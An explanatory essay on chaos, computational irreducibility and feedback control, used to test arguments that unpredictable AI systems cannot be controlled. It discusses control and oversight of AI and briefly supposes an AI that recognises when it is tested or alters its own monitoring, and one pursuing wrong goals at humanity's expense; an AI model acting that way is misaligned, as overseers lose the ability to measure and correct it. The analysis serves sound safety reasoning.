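# Computational irreducibility, chaos and the control of AI systems

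## Prediction, control and the two sources of unpredictability

Debates about artificial intelligence now raise the question of whether people can control a system whose behavior they cannot predict. Engineers, meteorologists and computer scientists each have part of an answer. Some writers argue that people cannot control an advanced AI system because they cannot predict it. Their opponents reply that engineers routinely keep unpredictable machinery steady by measuring it and correcting it. Both sides borrow their terms from older fields, and an argument that confuses those terms can seem sound when it is not.

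### Determinism and prediction

A system is deterministic if its present state and its rules fix everything it does next. It is predictable if someone can work out a later state before the system reaches it. Physicists long expected deterministic systems to be predictable. In 1814 the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a "demon" that could calculate the whole future from complete knowledge of the present. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes how that expectation failed.

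A coin toss shows the gap. The coin obeys ordinary mechanics, and according to Wolfram Science, the website of a book by the physicist Stephen Wolfram, it is quite feasible to build a machine precise enough that its tosses always come out the same way. A person's flicks vary too much for this, so people treat the result as random.

An exact prediction specifies the state itself, such as heads on the next coin toss. A statistical prediction gives a frequency, an average or a range, such as roughly five hundred heads in a thousand tosses. Statistical predictions can be nearly certain even when exact ones are hopeless, so calling a system "unpredictable" means little without specifying which kind of prediction fails. It also matters which kind the user needs. The statistics of turbulent air are often quite regular, but a weather forecaster has to predict individual storms.

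### Chaos: errors that grow

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the best-known obstacle to exact prediction by accident. He was running a simplified model of the atmosphere, with twelve equations, on an early desktop computer and wanted a closer look at part of a simulation. To save time, he started from the middle, typing in a row of numbers from an earlier printout. The new run followed the old one for a few steps and then drifted away from it, and within about two simulated months the two had nothing in common. The computer was working properly, but it stored numbers to six decimal places and printed only three. In the American Physical Society's (APS) account, Lorenz had entered 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127, a difference of about one part in four thousand.

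Accounts disagree on the details. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine gives the digits as 0.785329 and 0.785. *Edward Norton Lorenz* (Emanuel, 2011), a memoir by a fellow meteorologist, and the physicists' society both date the episode to 1961, while *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) dates it to 1959. The earlier date is more believable because Lorenz described the result at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960.

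The famous three-equation model came afterwards. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wanted the simplest system that would behave this way, and found it in a layer of fluid heated from below. In the letters now usual, the equations are

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)
dY/dt = ρX − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − βZ

X measures how strongly the fluid turns over, while Y and Z describe how temperature varies across it and with height. Lorenz set σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28, and the simulated fluid circulated one way for a while, then reversed repeatedly at irregular intervals. Its state stayed within fixed bounds but never settled into a repeating cycle. Lorenz also argued that any bounded system that never repeats itself must be unstable once start-up effects have died away. In such a system, two states that no instrument could tell apart may evolve into quite different ones. He concluded that, beyond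 some point in the future, nobody could forecast the weather without knowing its present state exactly. His equations could not be used to determine how far off that point is for the real atmosphere, and he allowed that it might be a few days or a few centuries.

Chaos is bounded, non-repeating behaviour in a deterministic system where small differences grow exponentially. One part of this definition is sensitive dependence, which means that a very small difference in starting state becomes a large difference later. Exponential growth alone does not make a system chaotic. Two savings accounts that open with slightly different deposits also move apart exponentially, but their balances keep rising instead of staying within bounds, and anyone can calculate them decades ahead.

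An even smaller example fits on a pocket calculator. The biologist Robert May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, drew attention to what is now called the logistic map,

x → r·x(1 − x)

where x is an animal population as a fraction of its possible maximum, each application of the rule is one generation, and r sets how fast the population grows when it is small. For r between 1 and 3 the population settles at the value 1 − 1/r. Just above 3 it alternates between two values, then, as r rises, between four, then eight. Beyond about 3.57 the chaotic range begins, with narrow windows of regular cycles inside it. At r = 4 the chaos is complete. Two runs from starting values of 0.200 and 0.201 go as follows.

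| Step | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.546 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.273 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.449 | 0.513 |

The gap shrinks between steps 5 and 6, so the growth holds only on average. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is that average rate. If two runs start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, then after t steps their distance is about

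δ(t) ≈ δ₀·e^(λt)

for as long as it stays small. A positive λ is a mark of chaos; a negative one means that nearby runs draw together. For the logistic map one finds λ by averaging the logarithm of the slope's size, |r(1 − 2x)|, along a long run. At r = 4 the average comes to ln 2, about 0.69, which means that errors double at each step. Lorenz met the same doubling in 1963, in an idealised map that he drew from his fluid equations: an initial error ε becomes 2ᵏε after k steps.

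From λ follows the prediction horizon, the time after which growing error makes a forecast of the exact state useless. Set the distance in the formula equal to the largest error one can tolerate, and solve for t:

t ≈ (1/λ)·ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose someone knows the starting value of the logistic map at r = 4 to within 10⁻¹⁵, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. The error doubles on average with each step, so it fills the whole range of x, which has length 1, after ln(10¹⁵)/ln 2 steps, or about 50. A measurement a thousand times more precise extends the prediction horizon by ln(1000)/ln 2 steps, or about 10. Reaching 100 steps would require an initial error of about 10⁻³⁰. Because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision, each further step requires halving the initial error again, however good the instruments already are.

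In simple systems like these, one can predict as far ahead as one likes, given enough digits of precision. Emanuel warns that this may not hold where motion occurs on many scales at once, as in a model that Lorenz developed later. In that model, errors grow fastest in the smallest eddies and spread to the larger ones, so the prediction horizon stays finite even as the initial error shrinks towards zero.

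Statistical prediction still works fairly well for chaotic systems. At r = 4, the logistic map spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1 from almost any starting value, though nobody could say whether it will be there at step 400. May thought probabilities were likely to be the appropriate way to describe such maps in practice, even though the maps are deterministic. Weather services take a similar approach, which Lorenz suggested. They run many forecasts from slightly different but equally likely starting states and use the spread among the results to judge how far to trust them.

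### Computational irreducibility: work that nobody can skip

Chaos is a problem of information, since the forecaster does not know the starting state well enough. A second obstacle remains even for someone who knows it perfectly. To find a bank balance after a hundred years of fixed interest, nobody needs to go through the years one at a time, because a formula gives the answer directly. Some processes appear to have no such formula. The physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, called them computationally irreducible: one cannot find their exact outcome with substantially less computation than it takes to run them. ("Substantially less" has several formal readings.)

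Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change colour in step, each following a fixed rule based on its own colour and its neighbours'. Some rules produce stripes, so the millionth row is easy to predict, but for others nobody has found a quicker method than working out every row. His argument for why this should happen starts from the fact that a computer is itself a physical system. If the process under study can carry out any computation that the predicting computer can, the computer has no general shortcut for predicting it. Wolfram suspected that irreducibility is common in nature, but this remains a conjecture for most systems, including the chaotic ones he expected to be irreducible.

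Wolfram says in *A New Kind of Science* that predicting an irreducible system takes almost as many steps as the system itself takes, but a machine that runs those steps faster will still have the answer early. For example, if an irreducible process takes a week on slow hardware, anyone with a copy of it and a faster computer can forecast it exactly.

The shift map is the clearest case of a system that is chaotic but not computationally irreducible. It takes a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and at each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. The map is chaotic because digits too far to the right to matter at first eventually reach the front. Wolfram shows two runs whose starting values differ by one part in a billion billion. They look identical for a while, then suddenly bear no resemblance to each other. Yet prediction takes little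 computation. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, called such a system "chaotic, but not complex". He observed of an equivalent system that a forecast t steps ahead needs roughly t digits of the starting state, but anyone who has those digits can simply look up the right one.

Moore then changed the rule slightly, so that each step also rewrites a few digits near the point and can shift the row left or right. With suitable rules, the new system can imitate any computer. Nearby starting points typically separate more slowly than the exponential rate seen in chaos, but nobody can work out a later state without going through the steps in between. So a system can be less sensitive to error than the shift map yet much harder to predict.

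Moore proved that his system has a third property, undecidability, which is stronger than irreducibility. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could always tell. One could then write another program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave, so H cannot exist. In Moore's system, the corresponding question is whether the system will ever enter a certain region from a given starting point, and no algorithm can answer it in every case, even when the starting point is known exactly.

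We can always find out what an irreducible system will look like after a million steps by doing about a million steps of work. Undecidability concerns whether a system will ever reach some state, and running the system may never settle that, because a state it has not reached after a million steps might come at the next. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all cases, but someone may well settle a particular case. Strictly, it applies only to idealised systems with something infinite in them, such as an endless memory or a position with endless decimals. In a finite machine one could in principle list every configuration, though the list may be far too long for any computer to go through. Researchers disagree about how much the restriction to infinite systems matters. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound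 but have no implications for humans, while Moore thinks it a mistake to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite.

### Open-loop control and feedback control

Controlling a system means getting it to do what one wants, or keeping it from doing what one does not want. One way to heat a house on a winter's day is to read the weather forecast at breakfast, calculate that the boiler has to run from three until six, and set a timer. This is open-loop control, which means choosing all actions in advance from a forecast, without checking the result. It works if the forecast is right and nothing unforeseen, such as an open window, cools the house.

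Or the owner might fit a thermostat, which measures the room's temperature every minute or so and turns the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21. This is feedback control, which means repeatedly measuring a system and correcting it based on the measurements. The thermostat responds to the cold whatever the cause, without forecasting the weather or when the children will open windows.

Feedback control has requirements, however. The thermometer must be in the room we want to heat, and the boiler must be able to supply heat faster than the house loses it. The correction must also come in time. The loop delay is the time between a deviation and when its correction takes effect. With heavy old radiators it is perhaps half an hour, and the room goes on cooling during that time.

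Unpredictability therefore harms open-loop control more than feedback control. An open-loop plan needs an accurate forecast over its whole length, so a long plan fails when the prediction horizon is short. A feedback controller takes a new measurement before each correction, so its forecast only has to be roughly right until the next correction takes effect. Engineers have even learned to steer chaotic systems with small, well-chosen pushes.

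### How a language model produces text

Most of the AI systems at issue are built around a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, which is a word or part of one. Over trillions of tokens, the training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a program can check. The finished model produces text through autoregressive generation. It runs once through its layers of calculation, called a forward pass, to compute probabilities for the next token. The program around it picks a token, usually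 by a weighted random draw, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The random draw is a source of unpredictability separate from chaos and irreducibility, and developers can switch it off by always taking the most likely token.

Each token a language model chooses becomes part of its next input, so one different word early in an answer changes the input to every later step, much as Lorenz's missing decimals changed the starting point of his simulation. Whether the difference then grows or fades has to be measured. Feedback control requires more than returning the output to the input. It also requires comparing the text with a target and correcting any deviation, which this loop need not do.

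## Stating the argument so that it can be tested

The argument from unpredictability to loss of control has several versions, which start from the theory of computation, the gap in intelligence between machines and people, or theorems about the limits of proof. Most of them reach a conclusion weaker than the claim that control is impossible.

### Irreducible computation and the price of a guarantee

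Stephen Wolfram applied his idea of computational irreducibility to AI a few months after ChatGPT appeared, in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History* (2023). He considers someone who wants to use rules to ensure that an AI will "never do anything bad". He argues that once the behaviour of the AI, or of the world around it, is irreducible, nobody can work out in advance everything that will follow from the rules, so nobody can guarantee the result. Tests cannot guarantee it either, because an AI that passes them all may still meet an event unlike anything in the tests, such as a new kind of earthquake. Wolfram also thinks that nobody can prove that the AI will never do anything "crazy", unless the definition of "crazy" is trivial.

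Wolfram thinks the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to build an AI whose behaviour is reducible. Such an AI cannot use the full power of computation, so in his view designers must trade some of that power for foresight.

He allows that every irreducible process has pockets of reducibility, features that someone can predict by a shortcut, so guarantees about particular features remain possible. Whether "never does anything bad" is such a feature depends on what counts as bad. It is easy to guarantee that a program with no network connection never sends an email, but harder to guarantee that it never misleads anyone, because that depends on what people believe after reading its output.

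His most detailed example is an "AI constitution", a set of principles that people agree on and AIs then use to run the world without human intervention. However carefully people draft it, some consequences will surprise them, and they will dislike some of those. Wolfram contrasts this with human law, where legislators and courts add "patches" as new situations come up, which people cannot do if AIs run the world on their own. In engineering terms, the constitution is open-loop control, while patching is feedback control. The example therefore shows what people lose when they stop making corrections, but it does not show that their corrections would fail if they kept making them.

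Wolfram expects people to live alongside AIs as they live with the weather, arranging their civilisation so that the surprises do not matter fundamentally. He also points out that nobody can prove that a human leader will never do anything crazy. He doubted that the AI of 2023 was irreducible in practice. Data passes through most neural networks only once, which he thought too shallow for irreducibility. ChatGPT feeds its own text back in, so he suspected that it could carry out any computation in some formal sense, but he presumed that nearly all of its work was shallow. Anyone who cites his argument against a present-day system therefore has to show separately that the system is irreducible.

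Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) states the trade-off more sharply, arguing that a program worth running must have some behaviour that nobody can foresee. If you could completely foresee what it would do, you could write down the answer without running it. He expects that a program with any unforeseeable behaviour will have a lot of it. His evidence comes from very small programs, including one that correctly adds 1 to every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. He likens neural networks to trained wild animals, about which one can never be sure of anything.

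This version goes too far. A payroll program's owners know its rules completely, but they still run it every month because they need the figures. People can also foresee the one thing that matters without foreseeing everything. Nobody knows the alphabetical order of a million names before sorting them, but a programmer can prove that a sorting program will always put them in order. Wolfram effectively grants this point. He proves some tiny programs correct for every input, and says that a program can be free of bugs with respect to a property that lies in a pocket of reducibility. His argument supports only the claim that unrestricted computation conflicts with complete foresight.

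In November 2024 Wolfram discussed AI risk for more than four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI threatens human survival. According to the podcast's notes, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that alignment, which means giving an AI goals that fit human values, is difficult and that other goals might emerge instead. Wolfram accepted that there could be risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears. They discussed irreducibility and the limits of intelligence about seven minutes in, and irreducibility and probabilistic prediction an hour and three-quarters in. In New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a blogger describes Wolfram's remarks on irreducibility as scattered throughout, and credits the two men with understanding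 each other by the fourth hour.

In another listener's account, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, Wolfram explored how small accidental quirks in machine learning could give an AI goals that nobody intended, but he did not share Yudkowsky's intuition that a capable system with an arbitrary goal would be lethal. A commenter on that account tentatively suggests that Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on irreducibility. This seems right, because Yudkowsky thinks he can predict the outcome he fears, which is that a capable system with the wrong goals will achieve them at humanity's expense. A shortcut for computing the system's every move would not improve its goals, and refuting the argument from irreducibility would not answer his concern.

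### Predicting someone smarter

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, bases his argument on intelligence. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and someone who can make the same decisions is just as smart. This contradicts the definition, so the supposition is false.

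The argument's weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict all of a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Someone with a copy of the system and a faster computer could learn every decision early by running the copy, without being especially intelligent. At best, the proof covers an unaided person. Even then, it shows only that the person would fail to predict at least one decision, not which decisions or how many. A beginner cannot predict every move of a chess grandmaster, but can predict that the grandmaster will respond to a check, because the rules require it.

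Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know its individual moves in advance but did know that it would try to win. He concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible, but that people can still strive for safer AI. The claim that fully safe AI is impossible also requires a reason to think that an unpredicted decision might do harm before anything stopped it, and the proof does not provide one.

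### From universality to unavoidable misalignment

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove mathematically that misalignment is inevitable. The paper, whose senior author is Hector Zenil of King's College London, starts from computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can. It holds that artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, must be universal. Simpler formal systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, are predictable but cannot express enough for general intelligence.

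The next step uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that in any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, there are true statements the system cannot prove. The authors argue that a universal AI will run into such statements and will have to decide what to do by rules of thumb or outside data, with results that may be unpredictable. Adding constraints from outside does not help, because they form a larger formal system with unprovable truths of its own. The authors conclude that no finite hierarchy of controls can guarantee full predictability or alignment.

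The preprint supports this with the halting problem. An AI agent could simulate a computer program internally, settling on a constant output if the program stops and continuing to change its output if it never does. A method that could tell, for every possible agent, whether its outputs will settle would therefore solve the halting problem, which no method can do. The preprint then infers that steering an AI is impossible "for exactly the same reason".

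That inference does not hold, because a question that is undecidable in general may still be answerable for a particular agent. The argument also concerns whether an agent's outputs settle, not whether they are acceptable. An agent could settle on something harmful, or vary its harmless answers forever. Gödel's theorem does not prevent designers from having an AI stop and ask a person when it cannot prove that an action is permitted, though this would make the AI slower and less useful.

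Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also use "irreducible" differently from Wolfram. They apply it to behaviour that nobody can reduce to understandable principles in order to control it, whereas Wolfram's term concerns only the work needed to find an exact outcome. Their usage makes "irreducible, therefore uncontrollable" true by definition, so they would have to show that AI systems are irreducible in this much stronger sense, and universality alone is not enough to establish that.

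In the journal version, published in *PNAS Nexus*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) deny that a central orchestrator can have "full" control but leave room for "soft controllability". King's College London's announcement, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, likewise describes perfect, guaranteed alignment as impossible.

### Many different agents as a remedy

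The preprint treats misalignment as unavoidable and proposes to make use of it through "agentic neurodivergence", which means building many AI agents with deliberately different objectives. One agent might maximise good outcomes, another follow moral rules, a third seek truth and a fourth look for novelty. The agents would compete and cooperate as species do in an ecosystem, so that none could dominate, and people could side with whichever agents were closest to human interests. This fits poorly with the preprint's claim that nobody can steer an AI, because siding with some agents against others is a way of steering the whole system.

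The preprint claims that the probability of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. It assumes that the agents are independent and have "orthogonal" objectives, meaning roughly that the goals are unrelated. If each of n agents turns harmful with probability p, independently of the rest, the probability that all of them do is

pⁿ

With p = 0.1 and five independent agents, the probability that all of them turn harmful together is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw turns them all harmful, that probability cannot fall below 1 in 100, however many agents are added.

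The failures of agents with quite different goals can still be correlated, because the agents may have learned the same error from the same training text or may fall for the same trick. The preprint suggests that similarities among the models it tested may come from shared biases in their training data. With the same numbers, adding agents also raises the chance that at least one turns harmful, from 10 per cent with one agent to 41 per cent with five. Diversity helps only if the other agents notice the harmful one and can restrain it in time, which would be feedback control by machines.

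The researchers ran ten debates in two settings among language models on ethical questions such as euthanasia, factory farming and universal basic income. In one setting, commercial models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok argued with a human expert in AI ethics, who tried to shake their positions. In the other, openly available models debated one another, and the researchers prompted two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to provoke the rest. A debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row.

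The researchers analysed 1,029 comments. They scored each comment's "opinion stability" by combining three measures: how its meaning related to the recent discussion (40 per cent of the score), and how far its complexity and its emotional tone had moved since the agent's previous comment (30 per cent each). They counted a change of opinion when an agent's score dropped below the topic's threshold.

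| | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateurs | One human | Two language models |
| Distinct clusters of meaning | At most 5 | More than 12 |
| Changes of opinion | Few | Many, mostly attributed to the provocateurs |
| Most easily influenced model | LLaMA | openchat |
| Overall tone | Positive | Positive, with temporary dips |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues see the variety among the open models as a source of resilience. They warn that the commercial models' stability could become a problem if such a model were misaligned, because it would be hard to persuade.

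The comparison cannot show that openness made the difference, because the two settings also differed in the number of provocateurs and in whether they were human. According to the preprint, the second provocateur is a likely reason for the open models' greater variability. More importantly, the agents only talked. None could do harm, and none had to stop another from doing it, so the debates did not test whether a diverse population keeps a dangerous member in check. They did show that some models easily sway others, which counts against the independence that the exponential claim requires.

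The commercial models' results are evidence against the more pessimistic half of the paper. The models mostly kept to their positions under deliberate provocation, although their developers had not forecast these particular debates. The paper attributes this consistency to the developers' guardrails. Control over opinions in a conversation is modest, but it did not require an exact forecast.

### The argument in numbered premises

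Put together, the argument for the strongest conclusion has five steps.

1. An AI system with general abilities can carry out any computation.
2. The behaviour of such a system is computationally irreducible.
3. Therefore nobody can predict its exact behaviour before it happens.
4. Nobody can control a system without predicting its behaviour.
5. Therefore nobody can control such a system.

A version based on chaos replaces the first two steps with the premises that small differences in the system's state or input grow exponentially and that nobody knows the state and input exactly. Yampolskiy's version replaces those two steps with the premise that the system is smarter than any person. All three versions lead to step 3 and then depend on step 4.

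The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues instead that any finite set of tests is consistent with countless behaviours that a language model could have learned, including some that turn harmful only in conditions nobody has tested. This problem of drawing conclusions from limited evidence would remain even for a model that was neither irreducible nor chaotic.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because a system capable of universal computation may be running a computation that is reducible. A laptop can carry out any computation that its memory allows, but its behavior is predictable when it is just displaying a clock.

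Step 3 also does not follow from the earlier steps, because a faster copy of an irreducible process can forecast it exactly. AI developers have copies of their systems and can run them before release. But the copy must receive the same inputs as the original, and a deployed AI's inputs come from customers, websites and other programs, which the developer cannot copy. Wolfram's remark about an irreducible environment is most relevant here.

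The word "predict" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 concerns exact prediction, while step 4 does not specify a kind. Step 4 sounds plausible mainly because controlling something does require some idea of what it will do. But the conclusion follows only if control requires exact prediction, which is much harder to believe.

### Does control require prediction?

The blog post *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* is the most direct defence of the fourth step. It condenses a longer article that its author wrote with Max Hellriegel Holderbaum. The post argues that nobody can know what values an AI has without predicting some of its behaviour. This is a reply to the many researchers who hope to avoid detailed prediction by giving an AI good values and trusting it to act on them. The post considers three accounts of what a utility function (a mathematical summary of a system's preferences)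 might be.

On the first account, preferences are tendencies to act. Rabbits like carrots, for example, in the sense that they tend to eat them. Knowing a system's preferences therefore already means predicting its behaviour. On the second, a system forms its preferences during training. Its developers must either discover them by running the system, which is fine for a chess program but not for something that might be dangerous, or find an independent way to predict what it will do. On the third, engineers build the preferences in directly, which the author calls a technological fantasy. Engineers choose a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, but knowing it helps little in predicting what the trained system will do. The author likewise objects that, without some further means of prediction, nobody knows whether what a system learns from human ratings will carry over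 to new situations.

This is a good argument for the post's modest claim that trusting a system in advance requires predicting only some aspects of its behaviour. But irreducibility rules out only a shortcut to the exact outcome, and it leaves pockets where some aspects remain predictable. Step 4 is therefore believable in its modest form, but it does not connect with step 3. It would connect if trust required exact prediction, but the post gives no support for that.

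The author discusses a version of this difficulty. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary system will behave like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. The author answers that the burden of proof then falls on AI researchers, who would have to show at least that their system will not run arbitrary programs while it works. Many AI agents now write and run code, so they fail that test. Any laptop fails it too, but its owner can still be sure that it will not print anything while it has no connection to a printer. Some limits on what programs can affect therefore hold even when we cannot predict what every program will do.

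Even the post's central comparison suggests that control does not require exact prediction. The author proposes treating AI as people treated fire, by confining it to tightly limited tasks. People who cook over a hearth surround the fire with stone, watch it and keep water nearby, without calculating the shape of the flames.

*The Impossibility of AI Containment* (Haider, 2024) defines complete control of an AI as the ability to predict its actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider then reviews five obstacles to such control, drawn from logic, ethics and computer science, including a proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible AI and state of the world, whether the AI will ever do harm. Under her definition, though, a single unpredicted action makes control incomplete, even if the action is harmless. For example, an AI that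 met every safety requirement but chose its words at random would not be under complete control.

Her recommendations show that much can still be done without complete control. She wants developers to detect and correct deviations from expected behaviour, monitor systems while they run and keep people in a position to intervene, while accepting a small rate of error. These are forms of feedback control. Her paper therefore argues against relying on perfect advance knowledge, and does not show that oversight is useless.

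### No forecast, no guarantee, no control

Three different conclusions often pass for one another in this debate. Each would take different evidence to refute for a given system.

| Conclusion | What it means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No exact forecast | Nobody can know each action before the system takes it | A shortcut or a faster copy that gives the exact action first |
| No guarantee | Nobody can be certain that a stated harm will never happen | A proof that the harm cannot happen, on assumptions that hold in use |
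| No control | Nobody can reliably keep the system within stated limits | Operators who keep it within those limits despite surprises |

The sorting program shows that a guarantee can exist without an exact forecast. Control, in turn, does not require a guarantee. A thermostat controls a room's temperature even though nobody can promise that the room will never fall below 18 degrees. A window might break on the coldest night of the year, but on almost every other night the thermostat will keep the room at 18 degrees or above.

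Yampolskiy argues for the first conclusion and infers the second in its broadest form, that no advanced AI can be perfectly safe. Wolfram does much the same but makes an exception for particular features. Only the preprint from Zenil's group states the third outright, and its remedy assumes that people can still influence what happens. A commenter on *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* asked whether the claim was that nobody can guarantee safety or that disaster is certain, and said the former was already well known. The author agreed that the argument does not show that disaster is certain.

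The lack of a guarantee matters more when the harm can't be undone. If a chatbot sometimes gives a bad recipe, its developer can count the complaints and correct it. But if a system's first failure could cause irreversible harm, correcting it afterwards would be too late, and a good average record offers little reassurance. For such harms, the second conclusion is nearly as serious as the third, unless someone can detect the failure while it is still developing.

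### What to check for a given system

Someone who has to judge the argument about a particular AI system can take its premises in order.

- Is the behaviour in question computationally irreducible? It is not enough that the system could run any program. The proponent has to say which output is irreducible, and why neither a shortcut nor a faster copy would reveal it in time.
- If the argument is from chaos, do small differences really grow? Someone has to change an input slightly, measure how far the outputs separate and how fast, and see whether the growth continues. Training runs and groups of interacting agents need measurements of their own.
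- Which prediction fails, and is it the one that the user needs? The exact wording of an answer may be unpredictable while the rate of harmful answers is steady, or while a limit on the system's access holds whatever it writes.
- Can feedback do what the forecast cannot? The operators must be able to measure the behaviour that matters and correct it strongly enough, with a loop delay shorter than the time in which trouble develops.
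- Does the AI system leave the measurements and corrections intact? A room does not disguise its temperature or disconnect the boiler. An AI that recognises when people are testing it, or can alter its own monitoring, may do the equivalent.

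## Checking whether a system is computationally irreducible

A system whose output looks complicated may still have a simple shortcut. Some of the cellular automata that Wolfram used to introduce computational irreducibility are clear examples, and they are small enough to check by hand.

### Complicated patterns with simple shortcuts

The simplest cellular automata consist of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A fixed rule sets the colour of each cell in the next row from the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The eight new colours, read as a binary number, give the rule its name.

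| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under rule 90, a new cell is black when exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. The pattern that grows from a single black cell is a large triangle filled with smaller and smaller triangles. Each number inside Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd when exactly one of those two is odd. The rule 90 pattern is therefore Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black and the even numbers in white. If the starting row is row 0, the cell x places to the right of the centre in row t is black exactly when t + x is even and the binomial coefficient C(t, k) is odd, where k = (t + x)/2.

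Lucas' theorem provides a quick test for oddness. C(t, k) is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in t. Take the cell 104 places to the right of the centre in row 1000, for which k = 552:

t = 1000 = 1111101000 in binary

k = 552 = 1000101000 in binary

Every 1 in the lower number is below a 1 in the upper number, so the cell is black. The cell two places to the right has k = 553, whose last binary digit is 1 where that of 1000 is 0, so it is white. The shortcut compares ten pairs of digits, while running the rule would require filling in about a million cells.

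Rule 90 has a shortcut, though you couldn't tell from its output, which looks like noise when the starting row is random. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) lists rule 90 as an example of the rules that lead to random patterns, a class for which, according to the paper, Wolfram thinks no shortcut exists. The shortcut works because rule 90 only adds, so each starting cell contributes separately to every later cell. After 1,024 steps, nearly all of these contributions cancel, and a cell is black exactly when only one of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black.

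*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) gives another example. The digits of successive powers of 3, written in base 6 one beneath another, look irregular, although they follow a cellular automaton exactly. Yet there is a shortcut, because repeated squaring reaches 3¹⁰⁰⁰ in 14 multiplications instead of 999. A system's appearance can also mislead because it may change later. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column seems random for about 250 steps and then keeps a single colour for at least the next million.

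### Rule 30, where nobody has found a shortcut

Under rule 30, a new cell is black when the cell above and to its left differs from the answer to the question "is the cell overhead, or the one to its right, black?" If p, q and r are the three cells above, from left to right, the new cell is

p + q + r + qr (modulo 2)

Without the last term this would be rule 150, which only adds, like rule 90, and has similar shortcuts. One multiplication makes the difference.

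From a single black cell, rule 30 draws regular stripes on the left of its triangle, but the column of cells straight down the middle looks like a series of coin tosses. Of its first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black. In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column:

- Does it stay non-periodic for ever?
- Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
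- Does finding the nth cell take an amount of work that grows at least in proportion to n?

The last question is about irreducibility. Finding the nth cell by running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell. Even a "yes" would not rule out a method that needed only a few million steps. Wolfram admits that his threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Nobody appears to have won any of the prizes. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on an independent website about the problem, listed all three questions as open in October 2026. A month earlier, Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column can settle permanently on one colour if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. In Rule 90, by contrast, the centre column stays white for ever if the starting row has just two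 black cells, one on each side of the centre. Condrey's result doesn't rule out a column in Rule 30 settling into a longer repeating pattern, even a simple alternation between black and white.

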